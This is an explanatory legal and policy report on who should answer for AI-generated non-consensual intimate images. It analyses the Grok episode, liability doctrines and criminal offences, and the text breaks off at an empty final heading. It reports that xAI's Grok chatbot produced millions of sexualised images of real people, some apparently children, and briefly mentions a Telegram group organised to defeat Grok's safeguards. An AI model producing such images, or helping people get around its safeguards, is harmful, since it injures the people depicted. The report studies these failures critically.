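# Who should answer for AI-generated intimate images: model developers, platforms or users

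## How a generated intimate image is made and spread, and who takes part

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is the usual term for sexual or nude images of a real, identifiable person made or shared without their consent. It covers ordinary photographs as well as fakes. A generated intimate image is NCII made or altered with an AI system. If it shows a child, it is also child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is illegal to make or possess in most countries.

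AI-generated intimate images go back at least to December 2017, when Reddit users ran a face-swapping model on pictures of famous women and produced dozens of nude images. By 2019, an app called DeepNude, which undressed women in photographs, had more than 95,000 active users. It did not work on men because its makers had trained it only on women. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) traces this history and describes how making such an image now takes little skill, one photo and a few minutes.

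The largest surge of AI-generated intimate images on record came at the end of 2025 from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. One corporate group had trained the model, ran the service and owned X, the social network where the images appeared. More often, separate parties do these jobs and may know nothing about one another.

### From the training data to the report

The first party involved in making a generated intimate image is the model developer, the organisation that trains an image model on a large collection of pictures. At this stage it has no particular victim in mind, but it can know what the collection contains. Researchers have found pornography, NCII and known CSAM in widely used collections such as LAION-5B. A developer can filter that material out, but Ding and colleagues cite work in which models could still produce CSAM afterwards. The developer can also test the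 finished model for this kind of output before anyone else uses it.

Next the developer decides how to release the model. If it keeps the model on its own servers and offers it through an app or a programming interface, it can still watch for misuse, tighten the rules or switch off a feature. If it publishes the trained parameters, creating an open-weight model, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer. The developer then cannot recall the copies or see how people use them.

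Open weights also make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune a model, or train it further, for example on photos of one woman so that it reproduces her face. The small add-on files that do this, called LoRAs, circulate on sites where people download models. Whoever makes such a file knows whom it depicts. The site's operator can judge the file by its name and description, and can delete it. Researchers cited by Ding and colleagues counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for faking images of people, most of them sexual.

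The next participant is the generation service, the app or website that runs a model and returns images to users. A user uploads an ordinary photo, perhaps from a yearbook or a social media profile, and types a request. The operator briefly has the photo, the request, the user's account and the finished picture, a combination no other company in the chain has. But it has no confirmation of consent from the person in the photo. xAI and X Corp., the company that runs X, acknowledged that they had no process for obtaining it, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canadian privacy law. An operator can work around the problem by refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photo and by checking each picture before returning it.

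The user usually knows better than any company who the pictured person is and whether she agreed. If the user posts the picture on a platform, a service where people share content, it arrives among a great many other uploads, and the file may not show that it is fake or that the person objects. The platform's staff may find out through automated screening or a complaint. They can then delete the post, suspend the account, and add the picture's hash, a short fingerprint, to a list they check later uploads against.

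Copies are harder to deal with, because deleting a post does not remove those that people have already saved and posted elsewhere. Even on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, researchers found that pictures could still be reached at their direct web addresses after the posts were gone.

The person depicted may become involved only at the end, and she has to find the image before she can report it. X Corp. told the Canadian regulator that, up to 6 March 2026, reports from users in Canada had led it to remove 126 posts containing NCII or CSAM. X had about 8.8 million daily users in the country, and Grok had generated millions of sexualised pictures worldwide. The removal figure covers only Canada and the Grok figure covers the world, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate, but complaints probably caught only a small part of the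 total.

### Three routes to the same image

Not every image involves all of these parties. On the first route, the user uses a mainstream generation service, a general-purpose product from a known company. Grok is the prominent case, but Ding and colleagues also cite *WIRED* reporting that people used ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to edit photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis. The company has ordinary reasons to offer photo editing and usually has some safeguards, which some users try to get around. The dispute is then about how good those safeguards should have been.

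A nudification service is an app, site or bot built or sold to turn ordinary photos of people into nude or sexual ones. Its operators cannot plausibly claim to be surprised by how customers use it, but the difficulty is finding them. Many of these services rely on ordinary businesses for hosting, log-in, advertising and payment, and those suppliers are often easier to reach.

In the third route, the user makes the image on their own computer with a downloaded open-weight model, adding a fine-tune for the person depicted if one exists. No operator receives or logs the request. The first outsider that could learn of the image is the platform where the user posts it, and if the user never posts it, there may be no such outsider. Before that point, only the developer, when it released the model, and the hosting site could have intervened. A duty to refuse requests would therefore have no effect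 on this route, though it would help a great deal on the first.

### Grok, December 2025 and January 2026

xAI first gave Grok image generation in August 2024, using another company's model, and moved to one of its own that December. In March 2025 it extended the feature to @Grok, an account on X that answers other users in public. About a month later the account could edit existing pictures too. A new model in July, Grok Imagine, kept the face in an edited photo closer to the original. These dates come from the Canadian findings, which draw on the companies' own submissions.

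On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. Clicking it took the user to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X. The companies said they became aware on 28 December that people were using Grok to make non-consensual sexual images, and that X Corp. started its crisis protocol the same day. That day, the @Grok account also posted an apology for a sexualised picture of two girls estimated to be 12 to 16 years old.

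Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, that the @Grok account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December. On that day Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and over the next nine days the account posted more than 4.4 million images. The button had been live for most of the quieter period, and the account had been able to edit photos for some eight months, so a new capability does not by itself explain the surge. The change on 31 December was publicity for a public tool that did not reliably refuse requests for sexualized images.

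The first firm limits came on 8 January, eleven days after the crisis protocol began. By the companies' account, xAI that day blocked @Grok from making sexualised pictures of identifiable people and restricted the account's image feature to paying subscribers. On 14 January X announced that nobody, including subscribers, could use the account to edit real people into revealing clothing. X promised to stop people generating such pictures by other means only in places where doing so is illegal, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026).

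The companies told the Canadian regulator that by 14 January the blocks also covered Grok's app and website. Outside checks contradict this. Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the app and website still let users make sexual content in private. AI Forensics, a nonprofit, had been sampling the @Grok account's output. Its *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of @Grok images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by 13 and 14 January, but that the app and website could still produce full nudity and sexual acts. In March X Corp. reported that "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" had fallen by about half, but it did not give the number of violations. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada declared the matter unresolved on 11 June. A day later IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI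 Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found sexualised deepfakes still on the service.

Anyone who prompts Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it, a company spokesperson said in a statement carried by TechSpot. In Canada, the companies behind Grok argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate". The Commissioner disagreed because the companies had developed the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public as a business.

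The file also weakens any claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. xAI's privacy assessment had listed sexual exploitation and blackmail among the possible uses of photorealistic images, but rated the periodic generation of sexualised fakes a "low" risk, given the safeguards in place. xAI had not assessed the @Grok account separately because it considered the account only another way into the same service. Most of the misuse happened there, because the account published its answers to everyone in the thread.

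Even a single corporate group can contain more than one possible defendant. xAI developed the models and ran the @Grok account, the app and the website, while X Corp. ran the social network and the version of Grok built into it. The two were sister companies under one holding company, which became a subsidiary of SpaceX in February 2026. Regulators and plaintiffs have since pursued several of these companies. The British regulator Ofcom's case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), was still open in October. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November, according to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026).

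### How many images, and of whom

Three groups sampled the @Grok account's public output. Conger and colleagues used posts collected by an analytics company. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, drew a random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures. Bouchaud (2026) reports the third sample in *Grok Unleashed*, the first of the AI Forensics reports.

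| Who counted | Images examined | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1–7 January | Sexual images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, in The Decoder | 20,000, from a total of 4.6 million over 11 days | People of either sex, adults or children, in sexual situations, underwear or swimwear | 65%, or about 3 million, of which about 23,000 likely showed children |
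| Bouchaud | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53%; in 2% of all images a person looked 18 or younger |

All three used AI models to sort the pictures, and people checked some of the results. Most of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million arises because Conger and colleagues counted only women. The Center's figure for women was almost two million, according to The Independent. The figure for children is less certain because it is scaled up from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone would allow a true total from about 19,000 to 28,000, and that range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age. Bouchaud, checking by hand, found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire in a sample of the same size from an earlier week.

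None of these totals is a strict count of generated intimate images. The Center's definition includes photorealistic people in swimwear, and Engadget noted that the Center's researchers did not look at the prompts. Its total of three million images therefore includes some of people who do not exist and some of people who asked for a picture of themselves. Bouchaud's data suggest that self-portraits were a small part of the total. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok, 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. These figures cover all mentions, including ordinary questions, and about a quarter of the mentions were requests for images. Bouchaud also describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, after which other users asked for sexual versions. All three counts leave out images made privately on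 the app and website, which were more explicit.

Conger and colleagues cite academic research on MrDeepFakes, a forum for sexual deepfakes that closed in 2025. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people.

The available figures on nudification services measure visits, apps and money, and Ding and colleagues collect the main ones. The analysis firm Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 such services in September 2023. In 2025 the publication Indicator audited 85 websites and estimated that the trade was worth over $36 million. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos. It put their combined downloads at more than 705 million, but this is a poor measure of abuse because people may have installed many of the apps for other purposes. There is no comparable count of images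 that people make on their own computers, and it is difficult to see how anyone could produce one.

Women and girls are the main targets. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women. Across the whole sample, the median apparent age was 22.5 for women and 31.5 for men. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Politicians are also targeted. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project searched eleven sites that specialise in sexual fakes and found tens of thousands of items depicting 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. A *WIRED* article of April 2026 reported that nearly 90 schools and 600 students had been affected worldwide, a count that can include only the cases that came to light.

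Less is known about the people who make the requests. Bouchaud found a face in 30% of the profile pictures of users who asked Grok for images, and software classed 83% of those faces as male. Estimating gender from first names, where users gave them, produced almost the same male share.

### The "Whack-a-Mole" map

Others take part besides developers, services and platforms, including hosting providers and app stores. Ding and colleagues mapped the other technologies involved, using more than a hundred sources such as academic papers, journalism, lawsuits and statutes, and included only technologies that several sources documented. Their map groups eleven kinds of technology into five roles. They then applied it to a few headlines about Grok, and the last column of the table shows the results.

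| Role | Technologies | In the Grok episode |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; models; interfaces such as apps and chatbots | Grok's models; the @Grok account, app and website |
| Distribution | Platforms and other channels | X |
| Proliferation and discovery | Communities that help people make fakes; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | A Telegram group devoted to defeating Grok's safeguards; Apple's and Google's app stores |
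| Infrastructure | Developer platforms, including model hosting sites; cloud, domain and log-in providers | None in the headlines |
| Monetisation | Payment processors | The limit to paying subscribers |

Distinguishing a model from its interfaces is useful because a rule aimed at one interface leaves the others available. When X put the @Grok account's image feature behind a paywall, journalists found that people who had not paid could still use the same model through the app and the website.

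The map also helps show where US law is limited. Of 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues read in May 2026, nearly all targeted the individuals who make, solicit or share the images, and five explicitly targeted technology companies. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours, applies only to distribution.

The map is a limited guide to responsibility. It shows that a technology plays a part, but not how much abuse involves it or how much would stop without it. Some links are also missing. Nudification services advertise that they use generative AI but do not disclose which model, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that has traced a service's model to its source. Someone with a fake image from such a service may be able to identify the site, and perhaps the firms that host it and process its payments, without knowing whose model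 made the image.

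## Legal models for making one party answer for another's abuse

The obvious person to sue over a generated intimate image is the user who requested or posted it, but doing so often achieves nothing. The user may be anonymous or live abroad, or may be what lawyers call judgment-proof, like a teenager or a person without savings who cannot pay what a court awards. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes how harm done by hard-to-find and judgment-proof users led people to bring claims against internet companies in the 1990s. Justice Clarence Thomas noted a related problem in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a US Supreme Court case about music piracy, writing that piracy is so common that pursuing each infringer "does little to stem the tide".

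A company is easier to find than the user who made an image, usually has more money, and can change a product for all its users at once. These advantages don't show that it did anything wrong. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) examined one reason to hold it liable anyway, which is that some private parties can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. He called this gatekeeper liability. It is a form of secondary liability, in which one party answers for another's wrong. A company can also be liable for its own wrong, such as selling a badly designed product. When a company's model generated the image, the two sides will often disagree about which kind of liability applies.

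### What the person depicted must prove

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act gives online services immunity for what their users post. Congress passed it in 1996, after two courts had treated similar services differently. In 1991 a federal court compared CompuServe to a bookseller, which is liable for a defamatory publication only if it knew or had reason to know what was in it. In 1995 a New York court compared Prodigy to a newspaper, which is liable for what it prints, because Prodigy screened its message boards. According to Zittrain, the New York court accepted that Prodigy might prefer to screen less after the ruling.

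Under Section 230, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A person depicted in a user's post who sues the service must therefore show that it helped create the content or that her claim falls within an exception, such as the one for intellectual property. Proving that the service knew about the image and left it up does not help her. Whether the immunity extends to an image produced by the service's own model is disputed.

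A safe harbour protects the company only while it meets certain conditions. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act is the best-known example, and *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) sets out its terms. If a site that hosts users' files actually knows of infringing material, or is aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, it must remove the material quickly. It must also respond quickly to notices, have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts, and not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It need not search for infringement, and courts have held that only knowledge of specific items counts.

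Section 512 helps with NCII only when the person depicted owns the copyright. She usually does if she took the photo herself, but if a former partner took it, the partner normally owns the copyright. Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act instead covers every kind of illegal content. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for what a user stores if it does not know that the content is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. It also loses protection from damages claims if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. A precise notice from the person depicted can give the host that knowledge.

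Both safe harbours are only defences, so the person depicted must still show that some other law makes the host liable. Compliance with section 512 is optional for a company that does not need its protection, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). By contrast, laws that order platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours apply whether or not the platform wants a defence.

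Under the UK's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom enforces platforms' duties, so the injured person does not have to sue. Platforms must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content swiftly when they learn of it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It has to show that the company's systems were inadequate, which can be easier than proving what happened to one image. The person depicted can complain to Ofcom but receives no part of a fine. Enforcement can also be slow. Ofcom's investigation of X was still open about nine months after the Grok surge.

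Negligence, the general law of carelessness, requires the claimant to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates. All of these are difficult to prove here. US courts are often reluctant to find a duty to protect strangers from a third person's deliberate act. The company will argue that the user caused the harm. Many courts also restrict claims for distress without physical injury.

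Under strict product liability, the claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect injured her, but not that the maker was careless. The difference from negligence is smaller in practice, because many US courts decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its usefulness. She may also have to persuade the court that an online service is a "product" at all. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive partly settles that question by expressly covering software. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

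### Comparing the cost of prevention with the harm

The usual starting point for deciding what counts as careless is *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), a dispute about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 while its attendant was ashore. Judge Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. He reasoned that someone who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

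Suppose, using invented figures, that a generation service handles 10 million photo edits a year and that one in 10,000 produces an intimate image of someone who did not consent. If each of those 1,000 images causes an average of $5,000 in harm, the expected loss is $5 million a year. An automatic check on finished pictures would cost $2 million and stop 80% of these images. It would prevent $4 million of harm, so a service without it would be negligent. Human reviewers would cost another $3 million and catch half of the remaining 200 images. They would prevent only $500,000 of harm, so the service would not be negligent for going without them.

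The answer depends heavily on L, the average harm. If L is $40,000, the reviewers prevent $4 million of harm, and the service is also negligent if it doesn't use them. The humiliation of a fake nude has no market price, so courts could reasonably choose either figure. B is also hard to estimate, since it includes the lawful pictures that the check would block by mistake.

Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence*, pointed out that even if the negligence calculation is perfect, a careful defendant pays nothing for the harm that remains, and so has no reason to count it when deciding how much of the activity to undertake. In the first version of the example, the automatic check leaves 200 images and $1 million of harm, all of which falls on the people depicted. Under strict liability the service would pay that $1 million, which would give it a reason to offer the feature to fewer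 people, or to drop it if it was worth less than the harm.

### Choosing the party who can prevent it most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of accidents should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent them at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff turned this idea into a rule for courts in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). Under their test, the court decides only which party was best placed to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost and to act on that judgment, whereas under the Hand comparison the court makes that judgment itself. The party the court identifies pays for the harm and can decide which precautions are worthwhile.

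This suits cases in which the company has the relevant information and the court does not. xAI, for instance, had listed sexual exploitation among the possible uses of photorealistic images before the Grok surge. It also knew what its safeguards cost and how often they failed. The person in the photo could have avoided the harm only by keeping every picture of herself off the internet, which is burdensome and unfair to ask.

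On a simple reading, the cheapest cost avoider is always the user, who can prevent the abuse at no cost by not requesting the image. But liability changes behaviour only if the person expects to pay, and an anonymous user without money may not. In that case, which company is best placed to prevent the abuse depends on how the user made the image. If the user made it on a mainstream service, the best-placed company is probably the operator. If the user ran an open-weight model at home, the candidates are the developer, the site that hosted the files and any platform where the image later appeared.

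*Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (Fletcher, 1972) describes an alternative to deciding liability by cost. Its approach, based on reciprocity, considers only the risks that the parties impose on each other and whether the defendant has an excuse. Drivers on the same road endanger one another to a similar degree, but a woman with a holiday photo online poses no comparable risk to the company whose service turns it into a fake nude. On Fletcher's approach, she has a strong claim to compensation even if a safeguard would have cost more than it saved. His argument is particularly strong for NCII, where the benefit of omitting the safeguard is often just a cheaper or more permissive product.

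### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

Kraakman's concern was lawyers and accountants who could stop their clients' frauds, but his conditions apply to any intermediary. As Zittrain reports them, gatekeeper liability is appropriate when:

1. the misconduct is serious and workable penalties cannot deter it;
2. the gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it;
3. they can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers prefer and whatever alternatives the market offers them;
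4. legal rules can lead them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties, such as customers whom a nervous gatekeeper turns away.

Non-consensual intimate images seriously harm the people depicted, and a service that gains users from a popular feature does not bear that harm. Violations of some rules are easier to detect than violations of others. Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who refuse people on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who monitor a client closely over time. A generation service that refuses to undress anyone in an uploaded photo acts as a bouncer, and software can handle most of the enforcement. If the service allowed such pictures only with real consent, it would have to act more like a chaperone, checking identities and perhaps contacting the person depicted.

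The hardest requirement to meet is that wrongdoers cannot get around the gatekeeper. An accountant can stop a fraud if no company can sell shares without an accountant's signature. But someone refused by an image-generation service can try another service, a nudification site or a model on their own computer. Strict duties on well-known companies could therefore make their services safer while the most determined users carry on elsewhere.

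This objection is weaker when applied to casual users. The surge on the @Grok account followed Musk's promotion of a feature that had existed for months. Many of these users seem to have responded to a convenient, popular public tool, and some would probably not have looked for a substitute, though there is no good measure of how many. Others may have moved to Grok's app and website after xAI restricted the account.

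Kraakman's condition is best applied separately to each type of user and company. A platform can delete an image whatever tool made it, although the user can post it again on another platform. Several companies may also achieve together what none could alone. Tuch (2010) observed in *Multiple Gatekeepers* that lawyers, bankers and accountants form an interlocking web of protection in corporate deals, while most theory assumed a single gatekeeper.

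In 2006, Zittrain expected that as file-sharing moved to software with no central service to shut down, pressure would shift to the software's developers. They might have to build the software so that they could recall or modify it later. Open-weight models raise the same problem because people can also use them without an intermediary.

### Why liability for others' acts leads to over-removal

An intermediary that must pay for its users' wrongs has an incentive to delete lawful material. Suppose a platform receives a complaint about a post, the post has a 10% chance of being unlawful, and leaving up an unlawful post costs $10,000. Keeping the post has an expected cost of $1,000, while deleting it costs perhaps a few cents of advertising revenue. The platform will delete it and every similar post, and nine out of ten of those deletions will be mistakes. The people whose lawful posts are deleted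 bear the loss and can seldom sue over it.

The problem grows as the rule becomes stricter and as lawful material becomes harder to tell from unlawful material. Zittrain cites the legal scholar Assaf Hamdani's argument that strict liability for online gatekeepers would deter too much. *Cox* illustrates collateral damage on a larger scale. An internet provider can usually see which connection someone used for piracy but not who used it, so to avoid liability it might have to disconnect a whole household, university residence or hospital.

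For NCII, the lawful material at risk of removal includes consensual adult work, sex education, news photographs and ordinary swimwear pictures. A moderator cannot tell from an image whether the person depicted consented. But a complaint from that person is much better evidence than a defamation complaint, which requires someone to judge whether a statement is true. If a verified person objects to a nude picture of herself, deleting it will rarely be a mistake. The risk of wrongful removal is greater when anyone can complain without proving who they are, or when a company is liable even for images that nobody has reported. In the second case, the company has to guess which images are non-consensual, and its safest option is to block all nudity.

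### Knowledge and intent after *Taamneh* and *Cox*

US courts have been moving away from making companies answer for users' wrongs just because they knew about them. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*.

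A defendant aids and abets a wrong by consciously and culpably taking part in it to help it succeed. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) explains that courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so weaker proof of one calls for stronger proof of the other. Mere inaction is rarely enough. The platforms had given the group's accounts no special treatment, and their ordinary services were only remotely connected to the attack. Without a closer link, a claimant would need to show pervasive, systemic and culpable assistance.

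The Court applied the same reasoning to guns in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that manufacturers knew some dealers were supplying drug cartels. The Court accepted that the manufacturers knew of some unlawful sales, but Mexico had not identified particular sales that they helped or shown that they wanted those sales to succeed. A developer that publishes model weights, knowing that some unidentified people will misuse them, could make much the same defence.

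*Cox* went further, though only for copyright. Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections used for piracy. Cox warned and suspended subscribers and said this ended 98% of the infringement identified. In that period it permanently cut off 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

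All nine justices ruled for Cox in March 2026, and six joined Thomas's opinion. It holds that a provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A claimant can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced infringement, for example by advertising the service for that purpose, or that the service is tailored to infringement. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough.

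Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new limit. She would have kept aiding and abetting as another basis for liability, which lets a court infer intent when someone goes ahead knowing that a harmful result is substantially certain. Cox would not be liable under her approach because it knew only which connection people had used, not who had used it. She warned that the majority's rule would let a provider knowingly sell a connection to a website that hosts only pirated material.

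The two opinions have very different consequences for image generators. An operator that sees the account, the uploaded photo and the request for nudity does not have the ignorance that protected Cox. On Sotomayor's approach, continuing to serve a user after repeated abusive requests could be evidence of intent, but on Thomas's it would not be enough by itself. Ochoa criticizes the majority for treating a continuing service like the sale of a video recorder. A manufacturer loses contact with the recorder once it is sold, whereas a service can cut off a customer it knows is misusing it.

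*Cox* did not change the law on vicarious liability. In copyright law, a company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it, even if it does not know the infringement is happening. The appeal court had found Cox not vicariously liable because subscribers paid the same flat fee whatever they did online. Ochoa expects copyright owners to rely more on vicarious liability, and he expects hosting sites to keep removing reported material to preserve their safe harbour. Vicarious liability will be less useful to a person depicted in a fake, because outside copyright it usually depends on a relationship such as employment.

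Neither ruling directly decides a claim about NCII under state law, but their influence may still be wide. The Congressional Research Service expects *Cox* to make it harder for copyright owners to hold AI companies liable for what users do, and Mann (2026), in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, expects the ruling to come up in disputes over AI. If courts applied its test to intimate images, a nudification service would probably be liable, because its operators advertise the abuse and sell little else, but a general image generator probably would not. A claimant against the general generator would then do better to argue that the company itself committed a wrong, through a careless or defective design or by making the image.

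The table compares the models, with US secondary liability as a separate row.

| Model | Trigger | Knowledge needed | Remedy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity (Section 230) | None for users' content, unless an exception applies | Irrelevant | None against the platform | Known abuse stays up |
| Conditional safe harbour (section 512, Article 6) | Failure to meet the conditions, plus a separate ground for liability | Knowledge of specific material, often from a notice | Removal; damages if another law allows them | Lawful material comes down after a bad notice; unreported abuse stays up |
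| Regulator-enforced duty (Online Safety Act) | Inadequate systems for assessing and reducing risk | None of a particular image for the duty to reduce risk | Fines and orders to change the service | Slow enforcement and no compensation |
| Negligence | Careless conduct that causes harm | The company should have foreseen the risk | Damages | Victims lose over duty, causation or type of harm; courts misjudge costs |
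| Strict product liability | A defect that causes harm | None in principle | Damages | Companies restrict or withdraw lawful uses |
| US secondary liability after *Taamneh* and *Cox* | Culpable help with the wrong; in copyright, inducement or a tailored service | Intent; general knowledge of misuse is not enough | Damages, sometimes a court order | Companies that knew of abuse but did not encourage it escape |

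## Penalties for people who make or share the images

Kraakman's first condition for holding an intermediary responsible for someone else's wrong was that workable penalties cannot deter the wrongdoer. With generated intimate images, the wrongdoer is the user, and there is a strong case for starting with penalties for users. The user chooses the victim, supplies her photo, asks for a sexual picture of her and decides whether to post it. Penalties for users also don't restrict lawful photo editing or consensual adult work, while broad duties on companies may.

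Under criminal law, a user who can't pay damages can still go to prison or get a criminal record. Police can also demand account records and search a phone. But they still have to identify the user, and a prosecutor has to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt.

### What counts as an offence

Countries differ on which acts are crimes. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly, found that many jurisdictions punish sharing a sexual deepfake of an adult. A smaller but growing number also punish making one or asking someone else to. The table gives the main offences and the maximum prison terms.

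| Place | What is a crime | Maximum prison term | Is intent to harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | Publishing, or threatening to publish | 2 years | Not for publishing, if harm resulted |
| England and Wales (Data (Use and Access) Act 2025) | Making or requesting | 6 months | No |
| South Korea | Making | 7 years | No |
| South Korea | Possessing, buying, saving or viewing | 3 years | No |
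| Australia, federal | Transmitting | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made or altered the image | No |
| Victoria and New South Wales | Making; threats | 3 years | Not for making |
| South Australia | Making or distributing | 2 years | No |
| Canada | Distributing; some threats | 10 years | Not for distributing |
| Ireland | Distributing or publishing; threats | 7 years | Yes, or recklessness about harm |

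The federal offence in the TAKE IT DOWN Act is narrow. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on a laptop does not commit it. If they publish the image, the prosecutor must show that they meant to cause harm or that publication caused harm, which can be psychological or reputational. Some states also punish making such images. In Florida, generating or soliciting one carries up to five years in prison, and in Texas, producing one carries up to a year.

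In England and Wales, the prosecution must show that the defendant intentionally made or requested the image without the person's consent and without a reasonable belief that she had consented. Motive is irrelevant, which matters because many makers want sexual gratification or a joke to share with friends, and those who hide the picture from the person depicted can plausibly deny wanting to hurt her. The maximum sentence is six months because only a magistrates' court can try the case. Sharing is a separate offence under the Online Safety Act 2023, punishable by up to two years in prison if the sharer wanted to cause distress or humiliation, or acted for sexual gratification.

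South Korea's law covers the most conduct. In 2024 legislators removed the requirement that the maker intended to distribute the image and made it a crime to possess or view one. This lets police pursue customers. A newspaper report on the police's annual figures, *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026), describes a recent case in which a man in his twenties advertised on social media that he would turn photos of acquaintances into sexual videos. Police arrested him and 112 people, all men, who had sent him photos and bought the results. Customers who only bought and watched would be hard to charge under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The drawback is that proving possession or viewing usually means searching someone's devices.

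A European Union directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise the non-consensual sharing of sexual deepfakes by June 2027. Each country decides whether to punish people who make such images for private use. The Netherlands, for example, punishes both making and possessing them with up to a year in prison.

### Civil claims against users

The person depicted can also sue the user. She does not need a prosecutor to take the case, she only has to show that her account is more likely true than not, and any damages go to her. In the United States, a 2022 federal law lets people sue over the disclosure of real intimate images. The DEFIANCE Act would extend that right to generated ones.

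The bill covers anyone who knowingly made the image, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it, which is considerably wider than the federal crime. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility, and labelling the picture as fake would be no defence. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks where members of Congress stand, lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the image is linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. With a fixed sum, the victim would not have to put a dollar value on her humiliation. She could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits. She would have ten years to sue, counted from when she discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later, and could ask the court to let her use a pseudonym.

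The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, during the Grok scandal. The House had still not voted on it by 17 November, when the media personality Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to press for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The campaign group Fight for the Future warns that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before this Congress ends.

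Even if it became law, the right would be of little use against users who are anonymous or unable to pay damages. Hilton said that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her exist online, too many for anyone to sue each maker individually. Companies can also sue users, as xAI has done, but any damages would go to the company.

### Arrests and convictions

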